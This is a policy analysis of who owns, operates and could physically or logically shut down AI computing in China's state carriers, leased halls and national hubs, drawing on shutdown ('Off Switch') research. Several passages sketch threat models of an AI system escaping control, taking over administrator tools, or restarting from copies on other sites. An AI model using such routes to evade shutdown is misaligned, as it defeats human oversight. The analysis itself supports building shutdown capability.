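# State-owned carrier clouds and national computing hubs in China: who runs them and who could shut them down

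## State-owned computing in China and what a shutdown requires

Much of the hardware that runs artificial intelligence in China has some tie to the state. It is in buildings that state telecom companies own, in regions that the central government chose for data centers, or in centers that provinces, cities and counties paid for. The government may be able to switch these machines off if it has to, but a shutdown depends on more than ownership. One organization can own a building while another operates it and a third runs the programs.

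### Carrier sites, hub sites and local computing centers

Three state-owned carriers, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, run most of the country's phone and broadband networks. They also own data centers, where they rent space to other companies and sell their own cloud computing services, such as China Telecom's Tianyi Cloud.

Under its East Data West Computing program, China's central government designated eight regions, called hubs, for concentrated data center construction, and ten zones within them, called clusters. Hub sites are defined by their location, and both state-owned and private companies build them.

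A local computing center is one that a province, city, district or county finances or owns, often through a company it controls. *China's AI compute centers*, by the consultancy Sinolytics, counts more than 30 cities that are developing such centers. Technology firms and state-owned enterprises lead the work, and the central government encourages localities to build somewhat ahead of demand.

These labels depend on ownership, place and money, so two of them can apply to one building. For example, building B02 in Wuhu, a city in Anhui province, is part of a China Mobile campus inside the Yangtze River Delta hub, where the carrier plans 18 buildings with 540 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment. 智东西's *探访芜湖数据中心* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on a visit, describes a five-story building with 1,468 racks and about 21 megawatts of power. By early December 2026, equipment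 filled more than 88 percent of the racks, and the first tenant was a leading internet company that the report doesn't name. The equipment maker ZTE installed the electrical and mechanical systems under a contract covering everything from design to maintenance. The report is flattering to ZTE, but that hardly affects its value as evidence that a state carrier owns the building while an internet company uses at least some of the machines inside. The big firms in the internet sector are private.

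This arrangement dates back to at least 2018, when Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent already had bases in China Telecom's park south of Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, according to China Daily's *China Telecom Cloud Computing Inner Mongolia Information Park* (2018). An official list of energy-efficient data centers, 北京市政府's *国家绿色数据中心先进经验与典型案例之一*, includes Shenzhen Telecom's Shenshan data center and adds in brackets that it is building 5 of Tencent's Ebu data center, so a search for either state-owned sites or Tencent's sites would find it.

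### Owner, site operator, tenant and regulator

Four roles determine who can do what at a data center. The owner holds title, though the building and the chips may have different owners. The site operator's staff run the data center day to day, which includes monitoring power and cooling, replacing failed parts and letting people in. A tenant rents space or machines and runs its own software there. The regulator is the government body that grants permits and can issue binding orders, but it usually doesn't control access to the site.

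China Mobile owns, operates and uses a computing center outside Hohhot. 新华社's *呼和浩特绿色算力产业发展观察* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, puts the center at about 20,000 AI accelerator cards, which the carrier uses to train its own Jiutian model and others. China Mobile could therefore stop that training with an internal order.

Some 66 companies and institutions have data centers in the same city, however, and elsewhere in Inner Mongolia one company can run a site while another owns or uses the chips. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists 221 megawatts of power for computing equipment at a campus in Ulanqab belonging to the private company VNET. Epoch AI used satellite images and a model of the cooling equipment to build its timeline of the site. It says only that the chips' owner and user is "possibly" ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok. Outsiders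 can measure physical signs of a site's power and cooling, but a lease leaves no such signs.

Leasing on this scale is common. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped more than 1,000 data centers in China building by building and found that the largest tenant leases a fifth of national capacity. A Chinese summary of the count, 鞭牛士Bianews' *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026), identifies that tenant as ByteDance and says nearly all of ByteDance's capacity is leased. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu use both their own buildings and rented ones. So the organization that decides what runs on a large part of China's hardware often does not own the building.

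The Chinese state is both a regulator and a shareholder of the carriers. Six central bodies jointly issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates the telecom industry, and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which exercises the state's ownership rights in the carriers. The carriers' private tenants answer to regulators, but they have no reason to take instructions from the carriers' shareholder.

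### Physical and logical control

Physical control, the ability to cut a machine's power or disconnect its cables, normally lies with the site operator, whose staff can reach the breakers and network cabling. Logical control is the ability to start, stop or inspect a machine's programs through software, and it lies with whoever holds the administrator's credentials. A tenant that brings its own servers holds those credentials. When a customer rents computing from a carrier cloud, the carrier keeps control of the underlying machines and can suspend the customer's account.

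Logical control is more precise than physical control. A site operator with only physical control can cut power to a room, row or rack, but cannot see which machines are running the program that has to stop. Someone with logical control can end one job and leave neighboring jobs running, as long as the software still responds to commands. But logical control is weaker than physical control against a program that has taken over the administrator's tools.

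A physical shutdown also has to be done in the right place. *大厂涌向乌兰察布，AI如何改变了数据中心这门生意？* (陈, 2026) describes a visit to a 12-megawatt Alibaba data center in Ulanqab, which has batteries that can power the whole site for 15 minutes and 14 diesel generators that should take over within about a minute. Cutting the grid line outside such a building would start the generators, and the machines would keep running until someone inside opened a breaker or the fuel ran out.

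### How much computing there is

MIIT publishes a running total of what Chinese officials call intelligent computing, meaning computing on AI chips rather than general-purpose computing or supercomputing. The total was 1,882 EFLOPS (1 EFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second) at the end of March 2026, according to vice minister Zhang Yunming in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). It was 2,185 at the end of June, up 177 percent in a year, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). That growth rate implies a total of about 788 in June 2025. The newest total is 2,592 at the end of September, which 周 and 赵 (2026) reported for Xinhua in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*. Capacity more than tripled in the fifteen months from June 2025, and MIIT's target for 2030 is 9,800.

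These totals measure capacity. MIIT's 2023 plan defined computing power as the ability of a data center's servers to process data and output a result, so an idle server adds as much to the total as a busy one. Utilization is a separate statistic. The Beijing municipal government's glossary, *名词解释*, defines a data center's utilization rate as the racks in use divided by all its racks, which measures how full the rooms are but not how the chips are used.

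Another weakness of the unit is that the 2023 definition does not specify a number format, although a chip's speed depends on it. AI chips are usually rated at 16-bit precision, at which they run at least twice as fast as at 32-bit. The same plan set a 2025 target of 300 EFLOPS for all computing, of which 35 percent, or 105 EFLOPS, was to be intelligent computing. The later totals are many times higher. Rapid construction must explain a good part of the difference, but the exact share can't be determined without knowing the format behind each number.

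For a shutdown, the number and location of machines matter more than their combined speed. China Mobile's Hohhot center reaches 6.7 EFLOPS with about 20,000 cards. At that ratio, the September total would correspond to roughly seven to eight million cards, or fewer if many of the chips are newer and faster. The ministry's totals do not separate state-owned machines from private ones. Outside counts start from electric power instead of computing speed. Everlyn and colleagues estimate over 24 gigawatts for data centers of all kinds and note that published estimates differ by a factor of 15.

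The state's role in computing may grow. BTW Media's *China puts telecom carriers into AI compute* describes a plan, still being drafted, to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centers. China Mobile and China Telecom would operate much of the network. This account is second-hand, and the plan could change.

### Why a government might want to stop the machines

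The fullest case for a shutdown capability comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let governments halt AI development on demand. They want one because they fear that people will lose control of advanced systems. They add that a government without this fear could still use the same tools, for instance against terrorism or when AI threatens to upset relations between states. One can accept this second argument without sharing the institute's forecast, and building the capability does not commit a government to using it.

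A companion paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), lists the interventions that a halt might need and grades each by technological readiness. Its appendix on emergencies gives two examples, a data center running an AI system that has escaped human control and one whose AI a criminal or hostile group is using for a large cyberattack. In both cases, a delay of hours matters, and the target is a particular program. A planned halt on training large models allows weeks of preparation and could cover whole sites at a time.

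Barnett and colleagues concede that measures of this kind greatly expand government authority over AI, and they count concentration of power among the dangers of AI itself. A shutdown mechanism that can stop a rogue program can also stop a competitor's product or a service that officials dislike. Most shutdowns would also affect bystanders, because a busy building like the one in Wuhu supports services that people use every day.

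Beijing has at least shown an interest in seeing more of what AI data centers do. Citing two people involved in the conversations, Liu reports in *China Tightens Control Over AI Data Centers* that officials asked large technology companies to put new AI data centers in specific locations, where the authorities would have a better view of their operations. Companies that built elsewhere would wait longer for licenses. The request resembles one measure on the American researchers' list, which is to concentrate AI chips in a small number of declared data centers. Liu does not link the request to a shutdown, and wanting to monitor data centers does not show that officials could shut them down.

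### Five steps from order to silence

A successful shutdown has five steps: find the machines, decide to stop them, pass the order to someone able to act, stop the machines, then confirm they have stopped and keep them off. If any step fails, the shutdown fails.

How hard it is to find the hardware depends on the target. For a halt on all large-scale training, a register of buildings and chips might be enough, and Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centers. Chips that report their own location do not yet have even working prototypes. In an emergency, the authorities have to trace one program to the hardware it is running on, perhaps through its network address. The appendix treats a system in a few known data centers as the hopeful case. Once copies run on home computers or networks of hijacked machines, the search could become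 practically impossible. These difficulty ratings are the researchers' preliminary judgments and no one has tested them in a drill, but the order is plausible. MIIT announced in September 2026 that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide. How much this helps depends on whether the monitoring covers only capacity or also who is using it and for what.

Ordering a shutdown requires an authority with the legal power to do so and enough information to use it. Someone has to decide what counts as dangerous, how much to switch off and for how long. Much of this can be settled in advance. Without agreed criteria, the argument over whether to act would take place during the emergency. The researchers rate a limit on the computing used for training as technically easy to define, but a measurable threshold for dangerous abilities as needing significant work.

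The order then has to reach a person who can carry it out, and the four roles matter most at this step. For building B02 in Wuhu, it could pass through China Mobile to whoever is on shift, possibly a maintenance contractor. That person can cut the power, but stopping one program while leaving the rest running requires the internet company's own engineers, who are outside the carrier's chain of command. An authority that knows only the owner's name may need hours to find them.

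Barnett and colleagues consider a shutdown fairly straightforward technically as long as the AI system is confined to data centers. That seems right for a single building, even one with backup generators. Shutting down a large service is harder because it is built to survive the loss of a building, so staff at several sites, perhaps under different owners, have to act at nearly the same moment. In its 2023 plan, MIIT told data centers to avoid single points of failure, to use two nodes and two network routes for important facilities, and to keep standby copies of important systems ready to take over, all of which is sound engineering against fires and power cuts.

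Confirming a shutdown requires evidence from someone other than the party ordered to carry it out. On-site inspectors, tamper-resistant cameras and electricity readings could provide it, and none of these needs new technology. Preventing a restart is harder, because a program can run again wherever there is a copy of it and some free chips. The appendix therefore recommends strict identity checks on cloud customers, so that an AI system or its operator cannot rent replacements. A tenant that already had leases in dozens of buildings would not need to rent anything new.

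## What the three state carriers own, lease and host

Each of the three carriers publishes one headline figure for its AI computing. In late March 2026, after the carriers announced their annual results, Ning's *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power* gave the figures as 92.5 EFLOPS for China Mobile, 91 for China Telecom and 45 for China Unicom. The figures measure different things, because China Mobile counts machines it leases as well as those it built, and China Telecom includes capacity it did not build. A carrier may be unable to stop a machine it only leases or sends work to, so the totals are a poor guide to how much the carriers could switch off.

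### What the capacity figures include

China Telecom owned 46 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity in 2025 and had access to about 45 more from outside its own fleet. Its *2025 Sustainability (ESG) Report* lists 46 EFLOPS as "self-owned" and 91 EFLOPS as "accessed". Its *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* gives 91 EFLOPS as the total of self-owned and accessed capacity, so the 91 includes the 46. Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026) also gives 46 EFLOPS for 2025, up 30 percent in a year.

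According to 张 (2026), in *中国电信2026年半年报*, China Telecom had 70.8 EFLOPS of its own at the end of June 2026, and its scheduling platform, Xirang, managed more than 118.8 EFLOPS. China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026), published in August, again defines the larger figure as self-owned and accessed capacity combined. So the carrier's own capacity grew by more than half in six months, while the capacity it accessed from others rose only from about 45 to 48 EFLOPS.

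China Mobile's computing capacity reached 112.7 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision, according to *中国移动上半年营运收入同比下降1.1%，算力业务成增长引擎，AIDC收入大增486%* (张, 2026), which does not separate built from leased machines. China Unicom still had "over 45" EFLOPS, according to 新华网's *中国联通上半年营业收入2014亿元* (2026), even though its investment in computing rose more than 80 percent from the year before. Perhaps the new machines were not yet running.

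| Carrier | March 2026 (EFLOPS) | End of June 2026 (EFLOPS) | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 92.5 | 112.7 | Self-built and leased machines |
| China Telecom | 91, of which 46 its own | 118.8, of which 70.8 its own | Its own machines and outside capacity it can access |
| China Unicom | 45 | Over 45 | Not specified |
| Sum | 228.5 | 276.5 | |

China Telecom reports 94 percent utilization of its intelligent computing, and China Mobile reports more than 90 percent. These percentages probably measure how many machines have a customer or a job. They cannot measure how close the chips come to their rated speed. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, found that 40 to 50 percent of theoretical speed is a good result for chip clusters in China during training. If so, a shutdown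 at almost any carrier site would interrupt someone's work, but the idle 6 percent of China Telecom's fleet would still be enough to restart a large program. That 6 percent is more than 12,000 cards, assuming the same ratio of cards to speed as in China Mobile's Hohhot center.

The carriers' own machines are also spread out. China Mobile's two biggest chip clusters are in Hohhot and Harbin, and CAICT calls the 6.93 EFLOPS Harbin cluster the largest single cluster run by any telecom operator in the world. Together the two provide about 12 percent of China Mobile's mid-2026 total. The rest is in smaller groups, some with as few as 100 cards. China Telecom has public computing centers in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou and other large sites near Beijing, in the Yangtze and Pearl River deltas, and around Chengdu and Chongqing. China Unicom plans one very large center, a second tier of sites for both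 training and running models, and a third tier of local sites that only run them. Stopping a large training run might involve one or two of these places, while halting everything a carrier owns would involve staff in most provinces.

### The carriers' share of the national total

The three March figures add up to 228.5 EFLOPS, about 12 percent of the national total of 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of that month. At the end of June the sum was 276.5 out of 2,185 EFLOPS, or just under 13 percent, though both percentages are hard to interpret.

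These figures overstate what the carriers own. Counting only China Telecom's own 46 EFLOPS, instead of the 91 that include outside capacity, lowers the March share to just under 10 percent. The share would fall to about 7 percent if China Mobile leased the same proportion of its total as China Telecom gets from outside, though there is no evidence that it does. The totals may also count some machines twice. China Daily's *AI-powered computing, connectivity in focus* (2026) quotes China Telecom's general manager, Liu Guiqing, as saying that Xirang schedules work across providers. A server that one carrier owns could therefore, in principle, be included in another's total.

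The dates do not quite match either. The carriers published their March figures with their 2025 results, and at least China Telecom's 46 EFLOPS is for the end of 2025. The national total was growing by roughly 120 EFLOPS a month. If it grew steadily from June 2025, it would have been near 1,500 EFLOPS at the end of December, and 228.5 would be 15 percent of that. A three-month mismatch therefore changes the share by about three percentage points.

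CAICT gives the national total for June 2025 as 788 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision. China Mobile's figure is also 16-bit, so number format doesn't distort a comparison between the two. The growth rate that MIIT later announced implies the same June total, so the newer national figures are probably 16-bit too. No precision is given for the published totals for China Telecom and China Unicom.

The percentages leave out the servers that tenants bring into carriers' halls, which are a much larger quantity. MIIT's national total should include those servers wherever they stand, but the carriers report only "self-owned", "leased" and "accessed" machines, and a tenant's private servers fit none of these categories. Electric power gives a rough idea of how many there are. China Telecom's AI data centers carry nearly 8 gigawatts, according to a broker's note summarized in 中财网's *中国电信算力投入加码* (2026). At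 the Hohhot ratio, the carrier's own 70.8 EFLOPS would need about 210,000 cards. At a generous 2 kilowatts per card, including cooling and networking, those cards would draw about 0.4 gigawatts, or 5 percent of the 8. The other 95 percent must be ordinary servers, empty capacity or other people's machines. This is a rough estimate, and the 8 gigawatts may describe what the buildings can supply rather than what they draw. But even if the carrier's share were three times as large, it would be only about 15 percent.

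China Telecom alone would account for around a third of the more than 24 gigawatts that Everlyn and colleagues estimate for all of China's data centers. China Daily reports that China Mobile has contracts for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centers, though contracted sites may not yet be running. China Unicom had over 1.15 million standard racks in mid-2026, 74 percent of them in use, while CAICT counted 10.85 million in the whole country a year earlier. China Unicom therefore holds up to a tenth of the country's racks, but only about 2 percent of the country's reported AI computing. Tenants' AI hardware does not account for the whole gap, because many of its racks contain ordinary web and database servers.

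The carriers' revenue confirms that they are landlords more than computing companies. In 2025, China Telecom earned 34.5 billion yuan from its data centers and 12.3 billion from AI and intelligent computing services. China Mobile earned 19 billion yuan from data centers and 5.3 billion from intelligent computing in the first half of 2026. China Unicom's data centers earned 28.1 billion yuan in 2025 (Lin, 2026, *China Unicom AI revenue soars 147% year-on-year*).

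### What the carriers are spending

The carriers are cutting their total investment and putting more of it into computing. For 2026, China Mobile budgeted 136.6 billion yuan, 9.5 percent less than the year before, including 37.8 billion for computing networks, up 62 percent. China Telecom planned to invest 73 billion yuan, with 35 percent for computing, up from a quarter in 2025. China Unicom planned 50 billion, with more than 35 percent for computing. The three computing budgets total about 81 billion yuan. By comparison, spending under the draft national data center plan would total 2 trillion yuan over five years, an average of 400 billion a year.

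At least one carrier's spending ran ahead of these plans in the first half of the year. China Telecom spent 32.4 billion yuan, nearly half of it on computing, and its computing spending nearly doubled from a year earlier, according to another broker's note in 中财网's *中国电信智能业务加速增长* (2026). 中财网's *中国移动算力智能服务爆发* (2026) reports that China Mobile's spending on its computing network rose 71 percent. China Unicom spent 37 percent of its 24.1 billion yuan on computing.

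Revenue from the carriers' own AI computing grew by 95 percent at China Telecom and 130 percent at China Mobile in the first half of 2026. If this continues, the carriers will have logical control over a larger share of the equipment in their buildings. Hosting is also growing, however. China Mobile's revenue from AI data centers, until recently a small part of its data center business, grew almost sixfold in the same period.

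### The carrier's own chip cluster

A carrier that trains its own model on its own chips, as China Mobile does in Hohhot, has both physical and logical control. China Telecom does the same with its Xingchen model. According to CAICT, the carrier's AI research institute trains the model on Tianyi Cloud's pool of 10,000 Chinese-made cards in the Lingang district of Shanghai. The institute uses Xirang and a second software platform, which comes from China Telecom's AI company. China Telecom's headquarters can give orders to the institute, Tianyi Cloud and the AI company.

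Even here, a carrier may depend on a supplier. ZTE provided the servers, network switches and two management software platforms for China Mobile's pool of 1,024 Chinese-made AI cards in Shandong. The branch's staff presumably hold the passwords, but if the management software failed, they would probably have to get help from ZTE's engineers to end a single job cleanly, or cut the power.

A carrier has less control when customers rent larger pieces of its hardware. A CAICT price survey of carriers, local state companies and private providers found that they usually charge per server per month for large training runs and per card per hour for smaller jobs. A customer that pays by the hour typically works inside the carrier's software, which can end the job. A customer that rents whole servers for months may install its own system on them. The carrier can still switch off or disconnect those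 servers, but may not be able to see or stop individual programs.

The carriers have the most precise control over models they run as a service. China Telecom's TokenHub offered more than 170 AI models by late September 2026, and China Unicom has a similar platform. Customers send text and receive answers from a model running on machines the provider manages. By withdrawing a model from such a service, the carrier could cut off all of that model's customers there at once without affecting other customers. Copies of the model elsewhere would not be affected.

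### Servers leased from a third party

A carrier's control over leased servers depends on where they are housed. If, for example, China Mobile leases 1,000 servers and puts them in its own hall, it has the administrator's credentials and the power switch, so the lease hardly affects its ability to shut them down. If the servers stay in the leasing company's building, China Mobile can still stop the programs through software, but another company's staff have physical access to the breakers. The figure of 112.7 EFLOPS could include any mixture of the two arrangements.

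China Telecom may have even less control over the outside capacity in its total. "Accessed" suggests that another company has connected its machines to Xirang so that China Telecom can place customers' jobs on them. In that case, the other company would still own the machines, operate the site and have the highest level of access to the software. China Telecom could withdraw its jobs and send no more, but it would have no obvious way to stop programs run by the owner or the owner's direct customers.

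These 48 EFLOPS are about 40 percent of the 118.8 EFLOPS that Xirang manages. An authority that assumed the whole total was China Telecom's own would overestimate by two thirds how much computing power the carrier can reliably stop. To stop the rest as well, it would need the names of the companies behind those machines and a way to reach each of them.

### Halls rented to a tenant

In halls that the carriers rent out, as in China Mobile's building B02 in Wuhu, the carrier has physical control and the tenant has logical control. Most of the power in carrier buildings seems to go to machines outside the carriers' own AI fleets, so a large shutdown would probably involve this arrangement more often than any other.

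The carriers also do business with private data center companies, such as Yixin, from Shenzhen. 西部证券's *核查意见* (2026) lists all three carriers among the buyers of Yixin's products and services. The document is the reply by Huasheng's financial adviser to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's questions about a plan by Huasheng, a listed textile manufacturer in Hunan province, to buy 97.4 percent of Yixin. Yixin employs its own manager to keep the machine rooms in all its centers running stably and safely.

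If a carrier rents a hall from a company like Yixin and passes it on to an internet company, the private owner's staff have physical control, the internet company has logical control, and the carrier has only its two contracts. If the government ordered the carrier to stop a program, the carrier would have to ask its landlord to cut the power or its customer to end the program, and either could want to see the order first. On paper, the site might still look like part of a state carrier's business.

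The Yixin deal also shows how little a change of owner affects the people who run a data center. Huasheng belongs to a state-owned group in Hunan, so the purchase would bring a private data center company under provincial ownership. Huasheng would nominate all three of Yixin's directors and send two senior managers. But the exchange noted that Huasheng lacked technical experience in the field and had no staff ready for the work. Huasheng planned a computing division of about five to ten people and wanted Yixin's existing team to continue the daily work. It had the core staff, including the machine room manager, sign agreements not to join a competitor for two years after leaving. Huasheng would therefore depend on those employees to carry out any order, including an order to shut down.

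Yixin sold a subsidiary for 96 million yuan because the center it owned, in the Nansha district of Guangzhou, had not obtained the required energy review. The buyer was a company controlled by Zhang Limin, Yixin's general manager and controlling owner. Zhang continued to run both the Nansha center and Yixin's other sites, but anyone searching a register for Yixin's property after the sale would have missed Nansha.

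### Headquarters, cloud subsidiary, branch and contractor

Each carrier is a collection of companies and branches, and an order from the top has to reach the right one. The state owns each carrier through a parent group above the listed company. China Mobile's parent, for instance, holds 68.67 percent of the listed firm through a Hong Kong subsidiary, according to 中国移动's *2026年半年度报告摘要* (2026). Group headquarters sets strategy and budgets. The cloud subsidiary runs the cloud service and its software, while provincial branches deal with local customers and sites. Maintenance contractors, like ZTE in Wuhu, may look after the equipment on site.

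Headquarters has strong influence over the people in these units because it can shape their careers. In August 2026 China Telecom's board appointed Li Yunzhuang as executive vice president. He had been deputy general manager of the cloud subsidiary and general manager of the Hainan and Zhejiang branches, and he is also a deputy general manager of the state-owned parent. Managers who want a similar career have good reason to follow instructions from Beijing, even when doing so costs their branch revenue. Executives who have worked at all three levels also know whom to contact at each.

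The carriers' provincial units are more likely than headquarters to have information about tenants. In Hunan, the state group that owns Huasheng reached a preliminary agreement with China Telecom's provincial branch to cooperate on networks, AI and data center operations. Huasheng was negotiating with a Hunan subsidiary of China Unicom. Provincial units that arrange business locally, which in some places includes running a city's computing center, will know the halls, contracts and contact persons better than headquarters does. If an emergency order named only a tenant, the carrier would have to search as many as 31 provincial organizations, unless headquarters kept a current list of who rents what. Such a list would cost little compared with the billions the carriers spend on computing.

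All three carriers have been reorganizing. China Unicom has cut management departments at its headquarters by almost 40 percent to remove bottlenecks and layers. According to 中财网's *中国移动算力服务爆发增长 智算收入暴增130%成新引擎* (2026), China Mobile has created a computing office, an office for selling AI output by the token (the small unit of text that models process) and a division for digital and AI services. A single computing office would be a natural place to send a shutdown order, but China Mobile set up its office to expand the business, and the office's powers over branches are unclear.

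Routine operations are moving from people to software. China Telecom uses more than 900 automated "digital employees" to run its cloud and network. It has cut repair visits by field technicians by 35 percent, according to Tomás (2026), in *China Unicom cuts capex, boosts AI infra spending*. Automation makes it faster to shut machines down through software, since a few people in a control room can reach machines in many provinces. Shutting them down by hand may take longer at sites with fewer staff on duty, and those staff would be needed if a program had taken over the control software.

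### What the carriers' scheduling software can stop

Each carrier is building software that treats its scattered machines as one pool. China Telecom's Xirang handles more than 20 types of chips and assigns jobs based on the available computing power, network and models. China Unicom's Xingluo platform is meant to monitor all computing power on the carrier's network and distribute work across it. By September 2026 it supported 30 types of Chinese chips. That same month, China Mobile's general manager, Chen Yangfan, named scheduling across regions as a priority.

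The carriers promote these platforms as a way to assign computing jobs to machines, and a platform that starts a job can ordinarily cancel it too. Which jobs it could stop depends on who owns the machines. On China Telecom's own 70.8 EFLOPS of capacity, Xirang should be able to end a job and keep it from restarting, and the cloud subsidiary's administrators should be able to do the same if Xirang fails. On outside machines, Xirang can probably do this only for jobs that were submitted through it. It cannot stop jobs on a tenant's servers in a rented hall unless the tenant has chosen to connect them to Xirang.

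A scheduler would also help find the target. It has to record which account submitted each job and which machines are running it in order to return the results and bill the customer. The operator of Xirang should be able to take a customer's name and list that customer's jobs across the country within minutes. If the operator had only a description of dangerous behavior, such as a cyberattack in progress, it would first have to connect the attack to an account, because the scheduler's records do not show what a program is meant to do.

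The scheduler's overview matters more as single jobs spread over several sites. China Unicom has trained a model across locations 300 kilometers apart at more than 95 percent of the speed of a single cluster. In a test in Hebei province, China Mobile and two partners trained a 70-billion-parameter model across separate centers at over 98 percent of single-cluster speed. Staff at each site see their part of such a job as an ordinary load, while the scheduler shows the parts as one program.

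The same software can undo a shutdown that bypasses it. CAICT recommends scheduling platforms partly because they can quickly use idle machines in a neighboring region when one region runs short or has a failure. If a technician cuts the power to a hall and nobody records the shutdown in the scheduler, the platform may treat the loss as an ordinary fault and restart the job in another province from its last saved state. Operators should therefore cancel the job and block the account in the scheduler first, then cut the power if the machines are still running.

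## The East Data West Computing hubs and who runs the sites in them

The hubs are eight regions where the central government wants companies to build data centers. Each company owns or operates its own site, so no single organization runs a hub. By March 2026 these regions had more than 80 percent of China's intelligent computing capacity. An authority that wanted to stop most of the country's AI machines would know roughly where to look, but it would have to deal with many owners in each region.

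### What the central government designated

Most demand for computing in China comes from the cities of the east, while the west has cooler weather and cheaper electricity, much of it from wind and sun. The East Data West Computing program is meant to meet eastern demand with computing done in the west. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025), a study for an Estonian defense think tank, compares the program to three earlier projects that moved water, electricity and gas across the country. The government launched it on February 17, 2022, with eight hubs and ten clusters. Five of the hubs are in the west, and the other three are the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou.

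By mid-2026 officials had added three zones that pair computing with power supply, and they called the whole layout "8+10+3". An example of such pairing is in Zhongwei, in the Ningxia hub, where a 500-megawatt solar plant belonging to the state power company Datang feeds a nearby computing park through four dedicated lines, according to Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026).

The table shows the hubs, their clusters and some of the investors Hanso lists for each. The Ningxia row also includes China Unicom, whose Zhongwei data center appears in a state television report, Xinwen Lianbo's *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026).

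| Hub | Clusters | Some of the investors |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Alibaba, VNET, China Telecom, China Unicom |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | Huawei, ByteDance, all three carriers |
| Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Baidu, ByteDance, China Telecom, China Unicom |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | CloudWalk, China Mobile, China Telecom |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Huawei, Tencent, NetEase, China Mobile, China Telecom |
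| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Huawei, three state banks, all three carriers |
| Gansu | Qingyang | China Mobile, Zijinshan Lab |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Tencent, Baidu, Amazon Web Services, China Unicom |

Hanso lists at least one state carrier and one other organization for every hub, including an American company for Ningxia. A site's operator may not be on the list. In the Tianfu cluster, for example, Xinhua's reporters visited a data center run by Leon Cloud Data, a private company that Hanso doesn't list.

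Data centers built in a hub must follow rules on energy and land. The program's 2022 requirements limited new data centers to less than 1.25 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computing equipment in the east, and less than 1.2 in the west. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, later said new data centers in the hubs would get more than 80 percent of their electricity from green sources. Local governments decide on land and building plans. In 2024 a planning committee in Horinger New Area, a development zone near Hohhot, approved the design of a site for Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. China Daily's *Volcano Engine Computing Power Center launches in Hohhot* (2024) describes four data center buildings with 100 megawatts for racks and their own substation.

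A government that controls land and permits has strong leverage over a company that wants to build, but less once the site is running. The committee that approved Volcano Engine's drawings has no staff in the machine rooms. Officials can still threaten the company's next project, which might settle a dispute over months but would be a slow way to stop a cyberattack.

The official bodies that Hanso names have oversight and coordination roles, not operating ones, although he describes the hubs as "central command and coordination points" that distribute work across regions. Each hub set up a leading group, a committee of officials, to oversee construction, and provincial leaders head the groups in at least four hubs. The National Data Administration, founded in 2023, coordinates the program nationally. Xinhua reports that regions mostly built their own facilities, which left "islands" of computing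 with different standards. Hohhot has a platform that monitors and schedules computing from several clouds, but the companies behind those clouds own the machines.

The leading groups could still help in a shutdown. Their members know who built what, and a provincial leader can call a dozen companies to a meeting. The companies' own engineers would have to shut down the sites.

### How far concentration helps

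CGTN (2026), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, reported that the eight hubs had more than 80 percent of national computing capacity, or at least 1,500 EFLOPS, at the end of March 2026. The national total has since grown by more than a third, so the hubs' share may have changed.

The eight hubs cover all or part of 14 of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions, and the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub alone contains two of the country's biggest cities. The 80 percent figure applies to the whole hubs, not to the ten much smaller clusters. An authority could still reach most of the capacity through fewer than half of the provincial governments.

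If the aim were only to stop the largest training runs, the list would be shorter still. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) counts 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI accelerators each. One office could keep a current contact for each of the 52. These are the obvious places to train a very large model, though the carriers' experiments with training across several sites suggest that they are not the only ones.

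Short distances inside a cluster would also help inspectors. According to Xinwen Lianbo, companies were building more than 30 data centers within a three-kilometer radius in Horinger in June 2026. A small team could drive from one to the next in minutes and check that the machines had stopped.

With sites this dense, an authority might be tempted to cut the electricity to a whole cluster instead of calling each owner. In Horinger, that would also affect the Agricultural Bank of China, the Bank of China and China Construction Bank, all of which Hanso lists as investors there, while the AI servers might keep running on backup generators. To stop the AI servers without disrupting the banks, someone has to contact each owner.

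Computing capacity outside the hubs could be as much as 376 EFLOPS, more than the 228.5 EFLOPS that all three carriers reported in March. At the ratio of computing power to accelerator cards in China Mobile's Hohhot center, that would be about 1.1 million cards. Some of this capacity is in large sites, such as the core node of a national supercomputing network, which has tens of thousands of Chinese-made accelerator cards. It is in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, which is not part of any hub.

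Good connections between hubs make it easier for a program to move from one to another. By the end of 2025 China had 145 trunk cables around the hubs, and signals took less than 20 milliseconds between hubs or from any province to a hub, according to 中国网's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026). An operator whose machines in Inner Mongolia went offline could switch to spare machines in Guizhou with almost no loss of speed for users.

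### Horinger: carriers, Huawei and private firms side by side

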